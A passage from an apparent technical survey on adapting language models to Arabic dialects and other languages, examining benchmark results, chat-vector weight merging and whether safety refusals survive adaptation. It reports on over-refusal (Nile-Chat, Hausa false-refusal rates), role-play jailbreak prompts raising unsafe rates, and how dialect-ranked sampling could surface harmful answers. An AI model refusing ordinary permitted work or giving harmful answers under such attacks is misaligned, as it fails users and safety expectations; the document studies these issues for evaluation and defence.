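The main result in the paper's abstract is that the 9B model beat a 13B version of Jais by 13% on DarijaMMLU, a test of 22,027 multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. Claude translated the questions from English and Standard Arabic. The 9B model started from Gemma, so the comparison with Jais mixes the effect of the Darija training with the advantage of that starting point. Comparing the 9B model with Gemma itself better isolates the effect of the training.

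The table shows scores both with no examples in the prompt and with a few solved ones. Belebele is a reading comprehension test with four options per question. In DarijaHellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Test | Solved examples in the prompt | Gemma 2 9B | Atlas-Chat 9B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarijaMMLU | 0 | 35.96 | 58.32 | 22.36 |
| DarijaMMLU | 3 | 56.38 | 59.31 | 2.93 |
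| Belebele, Moroccan Arabic | 0 | 31.33 | 74.33 | 43.00 |
| Belebele, Moroccan Arabic | 5 | 69.22 | 79.44 | 10.22 |
| DarijaHellaSwag | 0 | 33.61 | 43.65 | 10.04 |
| DarijaHellaSwag | 10 | 35.06 | 44.83 | 9.77 |

Giving Gemma three solved questions removed almost nine tenths of the gap on DarijaMMLU. Three examples can't have taught it Darija, law or history, so it must already have been able to answer most of the questions, but not in the form that the test scores. Atlas-Chat was trained on many questions in that form. About 77% of the questions Claude wrote from Wikipedia, or roughly 24,000, are multiple-choice, and the team describes them as similar to MMLU and Belebele. On this test, then, about 3 points of the 9B model's gain came from knowledge or understanding, and the rest came mostly from answer format.

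The lead over Jais holds up better, at 12.4 points with three examples. But before any Darija training, Gemma 2 9B already led the same Jais model by 9.5 points under those conditions, so most of the lead comes from the choice of starting model.

Format doesn't explain everything, since the 10-point gap on Belebele with five examples looks like a real improvement in reading Darija. Even with examples, the smallest model gained 6.2 points on DarijaMMLU and 16.0 on Belebele, more than the 9B model did. That makes sense if the small Gemma knew less Darija to begin with. Solved examples aren't a perfect control, though, because they can hurt a model's performance. The 30B Jais fell from 65.7 to 22.9 on Belebele with five examples, which is worse than guessing.

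Adding examples hardly changed the gap on DarijaHellaSwag. Atlas-Chat may have learned some common sense about everyday situations in Darija. It may also have adapted to Claude's style of Darija, because Claude translated both this test and much of the training data. A test by native Moroccan writers would help separate these two effects.

The gain in translation is much larger. On sentences from a collection that also supplied training data, Gemma 2 9B scored 0.85 BLEU and Atlas-Chat 9B scored 27.98. On chrF, which counts shared runs of letters and so tolerates some variation in spelling, the scores were 15.0 and 50.4. The gain is partly due to the test, which penalizes Gemma for lapsing into Standard Arabic even when the meaning is right. Atlas-Chat had also been trained on the collection's spelling and style. The team did not try giving Gemma a few sample translations, which might have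 led it to write more Darija.

Even so, translation is the best evidence that the training worked, because it shows a change in what the model writes, which further pretraining alone often fails to produce. The summarization results also support this. Claude, judging under instructions never to choose a summary in Standard Arabic, preferred Atlas-Chat 9B's summary to the original headline 59.8% of the time, compared with 13.8% for Gemma's. Atlas-Chat seems to have learned much more about how to write Darija than about new facts in Darija.

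### Nile-Chat

Nile-Chat starts from the 4B and 12B base models of Gemma 3 and goes through every training stage. Shang and colleagues continued pretraining on their 1.15 billion words of Egyptian Arabic, plus 255 million words that Claude had rewritten in Latin letters. Many Egyptians type this way, using numerals for sounds that English lacks, as in "7aga gameda" ("something great"). The team made one pass over the full corpus, then another over a smaller, higher-quality selection at a higher learning rate. They then trained the models for two passes over the instruction data and applied DPO.

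Nile-Chat's 1.85 million instructions come from an existing Egyptian collection, translated English sets, and translation tasks between Egyptian, English and Standard Arabic. About a quarter of the training text across all stages is in Latin letters. The instructions also include benchmark training sets, so some of the model's scores may again reflect training on the test format.

Nile-Chat had much more safety data than Atlas-Chat. The English sources included CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should decline or handle with care, and WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which contain harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's refusals. These three datasets had about 111,000 examples before translation. They made up around 6% of the instructions if nearly all of them passed the filters.

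The closest comparison is with Google's chat version of Gemma 3. On EgyptianMMLU in Arabic letters, Nile-Chat 12B scored 62.6 and Google's model 61.6, practically the same. On five tests in Latin letters, Nile-Chat averaged 53.9 and Google's model 41.6. On translating short sentences, Nile-Chat had a BLEU score of 32.2 and Google's model 5.2. As with Atlas-Chat, the model improved most clearly in the forms of the language that the starting model's developer had neglected, and its general knowledge changed little.

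The team also built a model with separate experts for the two scripts. They continued pretraining one copy of the 4B base model on Arabic-script text and another on Latin-script text, then merged both copies with the base model. *MixtureKit* (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, 2025) describes the method, Branch-Train-MiX, in detail. The merged model averages the three models' token embeddings and attention layers, which relate each token to the others. It keeps their feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, as distinct experts. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the top two. Because the three models have not been trained together, the merged model needs instruction tuning before it is useful.

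This model did better than the ordinary 4B Nile-Chat on most tests, for example 55.0 against 50.6 on HellaSwag in Latin letters. But the merged model uses about 6 billion weights for each token instead of 4 billion, so the improvement may not come only from separating the scripts. The third expert, the original base model, doesn't seem to have helped with Latin script, since a version without it scored higher on four of the five Latin-script tests. The team included the base model for its English and general knowledge but reported no English scores.

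### Correcting too many refusals

Besides refusing too often after instruction tuning, Nile-Chat mixed too much English into its Arabic and ignored requests for a particular length or tone. The team used DPO to correct all of these. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before DPO. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which was 0.5 for Nile-Chat, sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences from the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

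To reduce the refusals, Shang and colleagues reused safety examples, with the original answer as the preferred one and the tuned model's own answer as the rejected one. For a harmless prompt about how to kill a stuck computer process, for example, the original answer explains how, but the over-cautious model refuses. DPO then makes the explanation more probable and the refusal less so. Using the model's own answer helps because the training acts directly on the wording that the model tends to produce.

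But this works only for prompts whose original answer is helpful, such as the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that safety sets often include. If the prompt is harmful, the preferred answer is a refusal. The pair then strengthens the model's refusals if the model wrote a harmful answer, but if the model also refused, the pair marks a good refusal as worse than another. Such a pair mostly teaches wording and might make the model's usual refusals less probable. The team does not describe removing these pairs or say how many of each kind there were.

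The other pairs were simpler. For mixed language, Claude rewrote answers in natural Egyptian Arabic. For length and tone, the team wrote 1,000 short prompts and used the model's failures as the rejected answers. On the 4B model, full fine-tuning did better than LoRA for this last stage, both on benchmarks and in human tests, so the team updated all the weights, using about a tenth of the learning rate for instruction tuning.

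There is no published measurement of whether the correction worked. The Nile-Chat paper reports neither false refusal rates nor violation rates before or after DPO. The human tests may well have shown fewer unnecessary refusals, but we can't tell whether the model also began to answer more harmful requests. If a model becomes less cautious about everything, people who try it with ordinary questions will see only an improvement.

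### GemMaroc's small-data recipe

Skiredj and colleagues tested whether a model needs hundreds of thousands of instructions to learn to follow them in Darija. They built on the idea that a model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, and that instruction tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. They translated three small English sets that other researchers had selected for quality or variety, but kept more than a quarter of the examples in English to limit forgetting. They then trained Gemma 3 with LoRA. The table shows the 4B model's scores, all obtained without the kind of solved examples that helped Gemma 2. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems in English.

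| Training set | Examples | Passes | DarijaMMLU | English MMLU | English HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 32.80 | 51.10 | 47.65 | 74.75 |
| LIMA | 1,000 | 15 | 34.95 | 29.28 | 44.21 | 51.24 |
| DEITA | 5,000 | 6 | 42.67 | 51.35 | 68.97 | 53.15 |
| TULU | 46,000 | 3 | 47.53 | 54.14 | 73.95 | 55.95 |

With the largest set, the score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, fell by 18.8 points, although the paper's abstract claims that this set raised the Darija score "with no English regression". The authors report a 2.8-point improvement on GSM8K, but this is relative to the DEITA model, which had already lost more. They describe the 27B model's GSM8K score of 84.2 as minimal movement, although they also put it within 12 points of the starting model.

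Learning the answer format probably accounts for a lot of the Darija gains too. The model's English HellaSwag score rose by 26.3 points after training on data that were 72% Darija. That training can hardly have taught it so much about everyday life in English, so it more likely learned to respond better to this type of test. Three solved examples raised Gemma 2 9B's DarijaMMLU score by 20 points, so a gain of 14.7 points without examples is a poor measure of how much Darija the model learned.

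Training on a small dataset can still change a model substantially. The LIMA run went through its 1,000 examples 15 times at a high learning rate, and English MMLU fell from 51.1 to 29.3, close to guessing. Sentiment accuracy in Darija also fell, from 58.9 to 42.1. The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to how much of the starting model's behaviour, including its refusals, might survive.

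At 27B, GemMaroc roughly matched Atlas-Chat on DarijaMMLU (61.6 against 62.0) with about a tenth of the data, and beat it on DarijaHellaSwag (60.5 against 48.4). But GemMaroc started from Gemma 3, a newer model than Atlas-Chat's Gemma 2, so the training recipe may not fully explain these results. It did worse on sentiment (59.3 against 73.0), where Atlas-Chat had 86,000 native examples. The training took 48 GPU-hours, which is feasible for almost any university group. The claim that its carbon footprint is under 2% of Atlas-Chat's is less convincing, because it relies on a comparison with a hypothetical full fine-tuning run, and Atlas-Chat used LoRA.

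The only test GemMaroc's evaluation lists under "truthfulness and safety" is TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, such as false beliefs about health. TruthfulQA doesn't measure refusals, and GemMaroc leaves dialogue safety for future work.

### The AMIYA shared task

Results are hard to compare when each project uses its own tests. *Announcing the AMIYA Shared Task for Dialectal Arabic LLMs* (Robinson, 2025) invited teams to improve models for Moroccan, Egyptian, Palestinian, Syrian and Saudi Arabic, through further training or better prompts, and submit them for common evaluation. Six teams took part in the task at the VarDial workshop (2026). No starting model was best for every dialect. In the entry described in *MBZUAI at AMIYA Shared Task 2026* (2026), ALLaM gave the best results for Egyptian, Llama for Moroccan and Palestinian, and Aya for Saudi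 and Syrian.

The main measure of dialect in AMIYA, called ADI2, multiplies two scores for an output y when the user has asked for dialect C:

ADI2(y) = (how dialectal y is) × (how strongly a classifier assigns y to C)

An answer in Standard Arabic scores low on the first factor, and an answer in the wrong dialect scores low on the second. Neither factor depends on whether the answer is correct.

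Alali and Issam started from the eight-billion-weight chat version of Jais-2. For each dialect, they trained one LoRA module on plain dialect sentences and another on translations to and from English, then merged the two. In Moroccan Arabic, where each training set had only 10,000 items, the plain sentences raised ADI2 from 0.18 to 0.44 but barely changed translation quality (chrF++ rose from 0.31 to 0.33). The translations raised chrF++ to 0.42 but ADI2 to only 0.26. The merged model kept most of the ADI2 gain, scoring 0.38, and reached a chrF++ of 0.44, slightly higher than either module alone.

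Alali and Issam then had the model write 20 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest dialect score (ADI2). This raised the dialect score from 0.38 to 0.51 but lowered translation quality from 0.44 to 0.40. The dialect gain is partly circular, since they used ADI2 both to select the answers and to grade them. They call the procedure minimum Bayes risk decoding, but that method normally compares the candidates with one another, whereas theirs scores each candidate separately.

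ADI2 was a poor guide to answer quality in the official results. The entry had the highest ADI2 of all the teams for Syrian and Saudi, but human raters scored it much lower in these dialects than in Moroccan. Its ADI2 was higher for Saudi than for Syrian (0.464 versus 0.389), but both of its human scores were lower for Saudi. In an earlier test on Syrian, a Llama model reached an ADI2 of 0.78 with a translation score of only 0.14, so its output was very dialectal but mostly failed to match the reference translations.

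Selecting for dialect could also affect refusals without further training. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request nine times out of ten, always in formal Standard Arabic, and otherwise answers in dialect. In 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), and ranking by ADI2 would tend to place that answer above the refusals. This example is hypothetical, because neither Alali and Issam nor the AMIYA organizers report testing harmful requests. A team could avoid the problem by checking for refusals before ranking the answers.

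## Can chat and safety behaviour be carried over by combining model weights?

A small group may have raw dialect text but no instruction or safety data in the dialect, and no means of making any. It can still try the chat vector, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced for this situation in *Chat Vector*.

### Deriving the chat vector

The method needs three models: a developer's base model, the same developer's chat model, and the group's own version of the base model after continued pretraining. If θ stands for all the weights of a model, then

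chat vector = θ(chat) − θ(base)

θ(new) = θ(dialect) + θ(chat) − θ(base)

The calculation treats each weight separately. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.62 in the chat model and 0.45 after dialect training. The chat vector for that weight is 0.62 - 0.50 = +0.12, and the new value is 0.45 + 0.12 = 0.57.

The same sum can also start from the chat model:

θ(new) = θ(chat) + [θ(dialect) − θ(base)]

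For the example weight, this is 0.62 − 0.05, which is again 0.57. So adding the chat vector to the dialect model gives the same result as adding the dialect update to the chat model. The second form is more useful for thinking about safety because it starts with the developer's chat model, refusals included, and adds the dialect update. The refusals survive if the update doesn't interfere with them.

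A team can also reduce the disturbance by scaling down the language update. *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (2025) multiplies the update by a factor γ, which trades skill in the new language against instruction following. With γ = 0.5, the example weight becomes 0.595. More elaborate merging methods did not improve results in that project's first experiments.

### What the sum assumes

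All three models must have the same size and architecture, as *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) states, because subtracting one model's weights from another's requires each weight to have a counterpart. The models must also derive from the same pretrained model. If two models were pretrained separately, the same weight will serve unrelated purposes in each, even if their architectures match, so a weight difference taken from one is meaningless in the other.

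Combining weights can fail even when the models share an ancestor. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that weight arithmetic relies on the fine-tuned models staying in the same "basin" as their ancestor, a region of weights where the loss stays low. If they do, a model whose weights lie on a straight line between two points in the basin tends to work. But adding both full updates to the ancestor produces a model that isn't on the line between the two fine-tuned models, so a shared basin makes success plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

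Weight changes from chat training and dialect training can always be added together, but the combined model may not keep the chat model's behaviour. In a simplified example, a refusal signal passes through two weights that multiply, and the model refuses when their product is above 1.2. Both weights are 1 in the base model, so it does not refuse. Chat training raises the second weight to 2, so the chat model refuses. Dialect training lowers the first weight to 0.5. The product in the combined model is then 0.5 × 2 = 1, so it answers the request even though the whole chat vector was added. If dialect training had lowered the first weight only to 0.9, the product would be 1.8 and the model would still refuse. Real models are far more complicated, but the example shows why small updates are less risky.

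### Vocabulary expansion

Plain addition causes problems when a team adds new tokens to its model's vocabulary. Teams do this because models split text in poorly supported languages into tiny fragments, which slows them down. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 needs about 3.5 times as many steps for Amharic as it does with an expanded vocabulary.

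To expand a vocabulary, they train a separate tokenizer on text in the target language and pick its 10,000 most frequent tokens that the model lacks. Each new token gets a row in the input embeddings and another in the output embeddings (the output head). Each new row starts as the average of the rows for the fragments that used to spell the token, and continued pretraining then adjusts it.

After this, the adapted model has 10,000 rows with no counterpart in the original base and chat models, so the chat vector has no values for them. Huang and colleagues had the same problem with Breeze, a Chinese version of the Mistral model. They added the chat vector at half strength, leaving out the embeddings and output head.

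Leaving out those two matrices makes the arithmetic possible, but the developer's safety tuning never involved the new tokens. The model might not refuse a harmful request written in them, even if it would refuse the same request split into the old fragments. This is a guess, since neither team compared refusals with and without the new tokens.

Many dialect projects can avoid the issue by keeping the model's existing vocabulary. Yamaguchi and colleagues left out languages in Latin script because they usually gain less from new tokens, which suggests that a team working on Québec French doesn't need to add any. Adding tokens is easier to justify for an Arabic dialect on an old model such as Llama-2, which splits Arabic words almost into single letters.

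### The first experiments, in Chinese

Huang and colleagues continued pretraining the 13B Llama-2 base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They also instruction-tuned some versions on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and answers generated by GPT-4. They repeated the comparison on Chinese-LLaMA, which other researchers had already adapted. To test safety, they used 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven categories, such as insults, crime and physical harm, and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each answer was safe.

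The table gives the average unsafe rate across the seven categories, the unsafe rate for insults, and the share of answers to these safety prompts that were in Chinese. "Pretraining" here means continued pretraining on Chinese.

| Model and training order | Unsafe, average (%) | Unsafe, insults (%) | In Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional Chinese Llama-2** | | | |
| Base, pretraining, instruction tuning | 21.4 | 66.0 | 99.9 |
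| Chat, pretraining, instruction tuning | 7.9 | 13.0 | 99.9 |
| Base, pretraining, chat vector | 6.1 | 13.5 | 62.6 |
| Base, pretraining, instruction tuning, chat vector | 3.4 | 7.5 | 100 |
| **Chinese-LLaMA** | | | |
| Base, pretraining, instruction tuning | 1.7 | 5.0 | 100 |
| Base, pretraining, chat vector | 0.7 | 2.5 | 20.9 |
| Base, pretraining, half the chat vector | 16.2 | 47.5 | 99.9 |
| Base, pretraining, instruction tuning, chat vector | 0.6 | 2.0 | 48.1 |
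| Base, pretraining, instruction tuning, half the chat vector | 0.4 | 1.5 | 100 |

The chat vector carried over some safety behaviour. Adding it to the instruction-tuned Llama-2 cut the average unsafe rate from 21.4% to 3.4%. In one example, the model suggested ways to guess somebody's bank password, but declined once the vector was added.

But the results are less encouraging for a group with no instruction data, which can use only the versions without instruction tuning. The Chinese-LLaMA version with the full chat vector had an unsafe rate of 0.7%, but it answered in Chinese only about a fifth of the time, so many of its safe answers must have been in English. Similarly, when the Traditional Chinese version was asked in Chinese where to get drugs, it refused in English. Halving the chat vector brought Chinese-LLaMA back to Chinese in 99.9% of answers, but raised the unsafe rate to 16.2%.

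For a team worried about refusals, shrinking the language update looks like a better place to start than halving the chat vector. It keeps all of the chat training and part of the new language, while halving the chat vector keeps all of the new language but only half of the chat training. Huang and colleagues didn't try shrinking the language update.

They also didn't run the original Llama-2 chat model on these prompts, so we can't say whether the combined models preserved its refusals in Chinese, lost some or gained new ones. The closest evidence comes from a test in which the models continued passages likely to provoke toxic language. The average toxicity score was 0.16 for the pretrained base model, 0.07 after adding the chat vector, and 0.11 when the team instead trained the chat model directly on the Chinese text. This is consistent with the idea that direct training removes more of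 the chat model's behaviour, but the test didn't measure whether the models refuse requests.

The Llama-2 version with both instruction tuning and the chat vector was the safest on plain requests, but not under attack. On 1,000 prompts that asked the model to play a role, it gave unsafe answers 32.1% of the time, compared with 23.0% for the version with only the chat vector and 46.6% for the version with only instruction tuning. Instruction tuning may have made the model more likely to comply with role-play prompts.

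The method also worked on a Korean Llama-2 and on Breeze, where the combined models scored higher on helpfulness than versions with ordinary instruction tuning. The safety tests covered only Chinese.

### Later uses of the chat vector

Other researchers have since applied the same arithmetic more widely. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* used it on models trained further on rare programming languages, and the models' scores on coding problems rose by 12% on average. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) extended it to reasoning by scaling the difference in weights between a base model and its post-trained version, then adding the result to a Japanese model.

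Cantonese is the most informative later case for dialects. It is a separate language by most definitions, since Mandarin speakers can't understand it, but people in Hong Kong write formal texts in a Mandarin-based standard, much as Moroccans write in Standard Arabic. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining two Qwen3 base models on 784 million tokens and then added chat vectors. On a set of Hong Kong multiple-choice tests, the 8B model scored about 2 points higher than Alibaba's own chat model. The 30B model scored about 2 points lower than the model that supplied its chat vector, and it had trouble ending around 4% of its answers to one English test.

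Even after training on a large amount of Cantonese text, the 8B model still reasoned in Simplified Chinese before answering, like the model that supplied its chat vector. Adding the vector had carried over a behaviour that the team wanted to remove. Refusals might carry over in the same way. The method can preserve the original chat model's refusals, but if that model answers harmful requests written in Cantonese, adding its chat vector probably can't make the new model refuse them.

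Later training can also undo a successful combination of weights. When Cheng and colleagues then tuned the models on instructions, partly to make them reason in Cantonese, the average score fell by 20.5 points in the 8B model and 12.5 in the 30B model. They trace most of the loss to missing, shortened or endless reasoning rather than forgotten knowledge. Their tests don't include refusals.

### ElChat: training the chat model directly

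The chat vector cannot be used if the developer has published only a chat model. Microsoft, for example, withheld the base versions of Phi-3 and Phi-4 for safety reasons. Yamaguchi and colleagues designed ElChat for this case. It trains the chat model directly on unlabelled text, then restores some of what the training damaged.

The team first expanded the model's vocabulary, then continued pretraining it on up to 500 million tokens. They trained only the embeddings, the output head, and the first two and last two layers, which leaves 28 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released them.

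In the second step, they merge the trained layers with the original ones. Their main method follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but a straight line gave similar results and is easier to write:

W(merged) = W(chat) + α [W(adapted) − W(chat)]

In the outermost layer at each end, α is 0.7, which keeps 70% of the change, and in the next layer it is 0.5. This looks like adding a scaled language update to the chat model. ElChat learns the update on the chat model, so the update has already adapted to the chat weights around it, while the chat vector method learns it on the base model.

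Finally, they copy the weights for special tokens from the original chat model. These tokens mark where a user's message begins and where the answer should start. They don't occur in web text, so continued pretraining doesn't teach the model how to use them, but it can still change their weights. Han, Song and Park traced forgetting to the output weights of rare tokens, and these markers are an extreme case. Although the copying step affects only a handful of tokens, leaving it out lowered the Llama model's score on English school mathematics by 21 points. The step could also matter for refusals, because a model that no longer recognises the start of its own turn might continue a harmful request instead of declining it.

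### ElChat's safety scores

The team tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu, using translated versions of three safety tests. TruthfulQA, which GemMaroc also used, covers common misconceptions. ToxiGen and ImplicitHate measure how often the model assigns a higher probability to a harmless sentence than to a hateful one. Higher scores are better on all three tests. The table gives averages over the seven languages, calculated from the published scores for each.

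| Starting model | Test | Original chat model | Chat vector | Direct training only | ElChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 36.0 | 56.3 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ToxiGen | 9.4 | 22.4 | 19.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ImplicitHate | 9.3 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 36.1 | 24.6 | 21.7 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ToxiGen | 8.7 | 18.7 | 20.3 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ImplicitHate | 8.9 | 16.1 | 18.6 | 13.4 |

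The chat vector scored below the original model in one case, Llama 3.1 on TruthfulQA, by about 11 points. It was lower in six of the seven languages, all except Burmese. ElChat stayed slightly above the original on average. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that ElChat improves safety consistently, which is true of the averages but not of every language. With ElChat, the TruthfulQA score fell from 46 to 15 in Gujarati and from 45 to 22 in Tamil. On the two hate speech tests, the chat vector did better than ElChat with both models. A smaller experiment with Qwen3 14B in three languages also had mixed results. The chat vector raised TruthfulQA scores in all three, while ElChat lowered the Telugu score from 66 to 61.

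These scores are weak evidence about safety. The team also tested a Llama chat model with continued pretraining but no new tokens, and it scored 0 on TruthfulQA in Amharic and Tamil and 94 in Sinhala. The same kind of training can't have made the model completely untruthful in Tamil and almost perfectly truthful in Sinhala, so it was probably giving the same or nearly the same answer to every question. Some of the other swings in score may have the same cause.

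Direct training on web text roughly doubled the hate speech scores, even though this step used no safety examples. The models probably became better at predicting which sentences are likely in the language. A model with no preference between the harmless and hateful sentences would presumably score around 50, and none of these models came close.

Above all, none of the three tests contains a request that the model should refuse. A model could assign low probability to hateful sentences and still write one when asked. The experiments measure neither the violation rate nor the false refusal rate.

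The English results are perhaps a better hint about whether refusals survive, because refusals come from the same stages of training as the ability to follow instructions. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, Llama fell from 73 to 38 with the chat vector and to 47 with ElChat. Qwen2.5 fell from 70 to 39 with the chat vector and to 54 with ElChat. ElChat kept more of the original behaviour, but both methods lost a lot of it. When open-ended English answers were compared with GPT-4's, the original Llama won 34% of the time, while the ElChat versions tested, which covered three of the languages, won less than 3%. With losses this large, refusals were probably affected too.

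ElChat covers seven separate languages, several of them in scripts that the starting models handle badly, and no dialects. A dialect that shares its script and most of its words with a well-supported standard language should need less training and no new tokens, so adapting to it would probably disturb the chat model less. But we can't infer this from ElChat's results.

### A dialect case: Hassaniya

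In *Enemray*, Ahmed (2026) applied the method to Hassaniya, the Arabic dialect of Mauritania. He continued pretraining the base version of Google's Gemma 4 E4B on 20.9 million tokens, using LoRA in 12 of its 42 layers without changing the vocabulary. He then multiplied that weight update by 0.7, added it to the chat version, and tuned the result on about 46,500 conversations.

The finished model scored 12.6 BLEU on translation from English into Hassaniya, up from 8.8 for the original chat model. It kept 95.5% of the original's accuracy in school mathematics, but its score on programming problems fell from 88.4 to 74.4. Ahmed recovered most of that loss by turning on the model's reasoning mode. He gives no scores for the model after the addition but before the final tuning, so it's unclear how much the weight arithmetic contributed. He also didn't compare 0.7 with other values.

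One stated aim of the project was to preserve the chat model's safety behaviour, but the evaluation doesn't test it, covering only translation, error detection, mathematics, knowledge, programming and function calling. To limit forgetting, Ahmed mixed in 273 conversations based on the original model's answers, but their listed topics don't include safety either. The licences on some of the training data prevent him from releasing the model, so other researchers can't test its refusals.

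## How is safety in a dialect measured, and how safe are models before adaptation?

None of the dialect projects described so far tested whether its adapted model still refuses harmful requests. But researchers have recently tested several models, mostly in Arabic, before any adaptation to a particular dialect. These models usually refuse about as reliably in a dialect as in Standard Arabic, with differences of a few percentage points. The tests also show that safety scores can easily be wrong, and the error may be larger than the loss of safety that adaptation studies are trying to detect.

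### The before-and-after test

To test whether refusals survive adaptation, a team can give the original and adapted models the same harmful and harmless prompts in both the standard variety and the dialect, under the same settings. It then sorts the replies to the harmful prompts into refusals, harmful answers, sensible, harmless answers (such as advice to call a crisis line), and answers that miss the point or make no sense.

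Only harmful answers count as violations. Harmless prompts should include some that merely sound dangerous, since an over-cautious model will probably refuse those first. A separate quality rating measures whether a reply is fluent, on topic and in the right language.

If V is the violation rate, two subtractions separate non-transfer from erosion:

transfer gap = V(starting model, dialect) − V(starting model, standard)

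erosion = V(adapted model, dialect) − V(starting model, dialect)

The table shows some invented results, in percent, before and after adaptation.

| Pattern | Violation rate, standard | Violation rate, dialect | Refusals of harmful prompts, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 3 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 90 → 90 |
| Eroded | 3 → 12 | 4 → 20 | 90 → 70 |
| Never transferred | 3 → 3 | 60 → 60 | 10 → 10 |
| Never transferred, but hidden by poor comprehension | 3 → 3 | 4 → 60 | 10 → 10 |

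In the last row, the model refuses as often after adaptation as before, but the subtraction still gives an erosion of 56 points, only because useless replies became harmful.

### A perfect score from a model that couldn't answer

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) tested the chat version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language. They report a refusal rate of 100%, but Google's Gemini, which judged the replies, rated 96.2% of these refusals as low quality.

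The judge labelled each reply only as safe or unsafe, and the paper reports the share of safe replies as its refusal rate. Many of the safe replies weren't refusals. When a prompt asked how to steal candles from a shop, for example, the model replied with broken Hausa about the shop. The test therefore found a violation rate of zero, but it didn't measure how often the model refused.

The team then trained the model with LoRA on safety examples translated from English. Human editors had corrected 3,000 of these, and another 7,000 were raw machine translations. The team used instruction tuning (SFT) to train one version on the corrected examples and another on all 10,000, then applied DPO to each. The table gives the results for all five versions in percent. The false refusal and helpfulness rates come from 200 harmless prompts. Each quality score is the share of replies rated high plus half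 the share rated medium.

| Version | Safe replies to harmful prompts | False refusals | Helpfulness | Quality, harmful prompts | Quality, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 100 | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 | 16.5 |
| SFT, corrected data | 100 | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 | 20.3 |
| SFT, all data | 100 | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 26.8 |
| SFT on corrected data, then DPO | 100 | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 14.3 |
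| SFT on all data, then DPO | 100 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 | 13.3 |

Violation rates alone don't show the effect of training, because the first column is the same for every version. SFT taught the model to write recognisable refusals, but it also made the model refuse many harmless questions. The extra machine translations led to more recognisable refusals and fewer refusals of harmless questions.

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when to refuse, but the claim about DPO isn't convincing. After DPO, the scores and published sample replies returned almost exactly to those of the untuned model. Both DPO versions rambled about the candle shop without refusing, and both switched to Chinese when asked what *dahu* is (a Hausa food made from millet), as the untuned model had. DPO seems to have undone most of the SFT, or perhaps the training didn't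 build on the SFT versions as intended.

There are two other reasons to treat these numbers with caution. The paper marks the quality scores on harmless prompts as provisional for the four trained versions. The false refusal and helpfulness rates also contradict each other. If 9.6% of the untuned model's replies were refusals, the other 90.4% were at least partly helpful. A partly helpful reply counts as half, so the helpfulness rate should be at least 45.2%, but the paper reports 25.6%. The four trained versions have the same problem, so one of the two rates must have been calculated differently from the way the paper describes.

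Gemini wasn't a strict judge of helpfulness, either. Both SFT versions described *dahu* in fluent Hausa as some kind of organisation, and Gemini rated both replies helpful and high quality.

Hausa is a separate language, and Qwen2.5 7B evidently writes it very badly. A model that knows Standard Arabic will understand much more of an Arabic dialect, so useless replies should be less common. In a small model or a distant dialect, however, useless replies could still hide the model's failure to refuse.

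### The same prompts in six varieties of Arabic

The best evidence on transfer to dialects comes from Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*. They collected 8,270 harmful prompts, mostly from existing safety tests, and had people check them. Each prompt appears in MSA and in Saudi, Moroccan, Syrian, Lebanese and Egyptian Arabic, for a total of 49,620. Because the request stays the same, any difference in safety between varieties should come from the wording.

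Measuring safety in a dialect depends on how well the prompts are translated. Lemofouet and colleagues found that machine translation softens harmful language, and their editors had to restore it. A softened prompt would make a model look safer in the dialect than it is. For SalamahBench, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash translated each prompt from MSA, criticised its own draft and revised it. It initially refused 157 translations, and repeated attempts or another model resolved all but two. Native speakers checked 120 Egyptian translations and rated them on average 4.98 out of 5 for preserving the harmful intent and 4.59 for authentic dialect. Nobody has yet checked the other four dialects in this way.

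The team tested three Arabic models, ALLaM 2, Fanar 2 and Karnak 1, in all six varieties. An automatic judge, Qwen3Guard, labelled the replies. The main score is the average violation rate across eleven kinds of harm, such as weapons, privacy and hate speech, weighted equally. It also counts "controversial" replies, whose harmfulness depends on context, as violations, so it's stricter than most violation rates.

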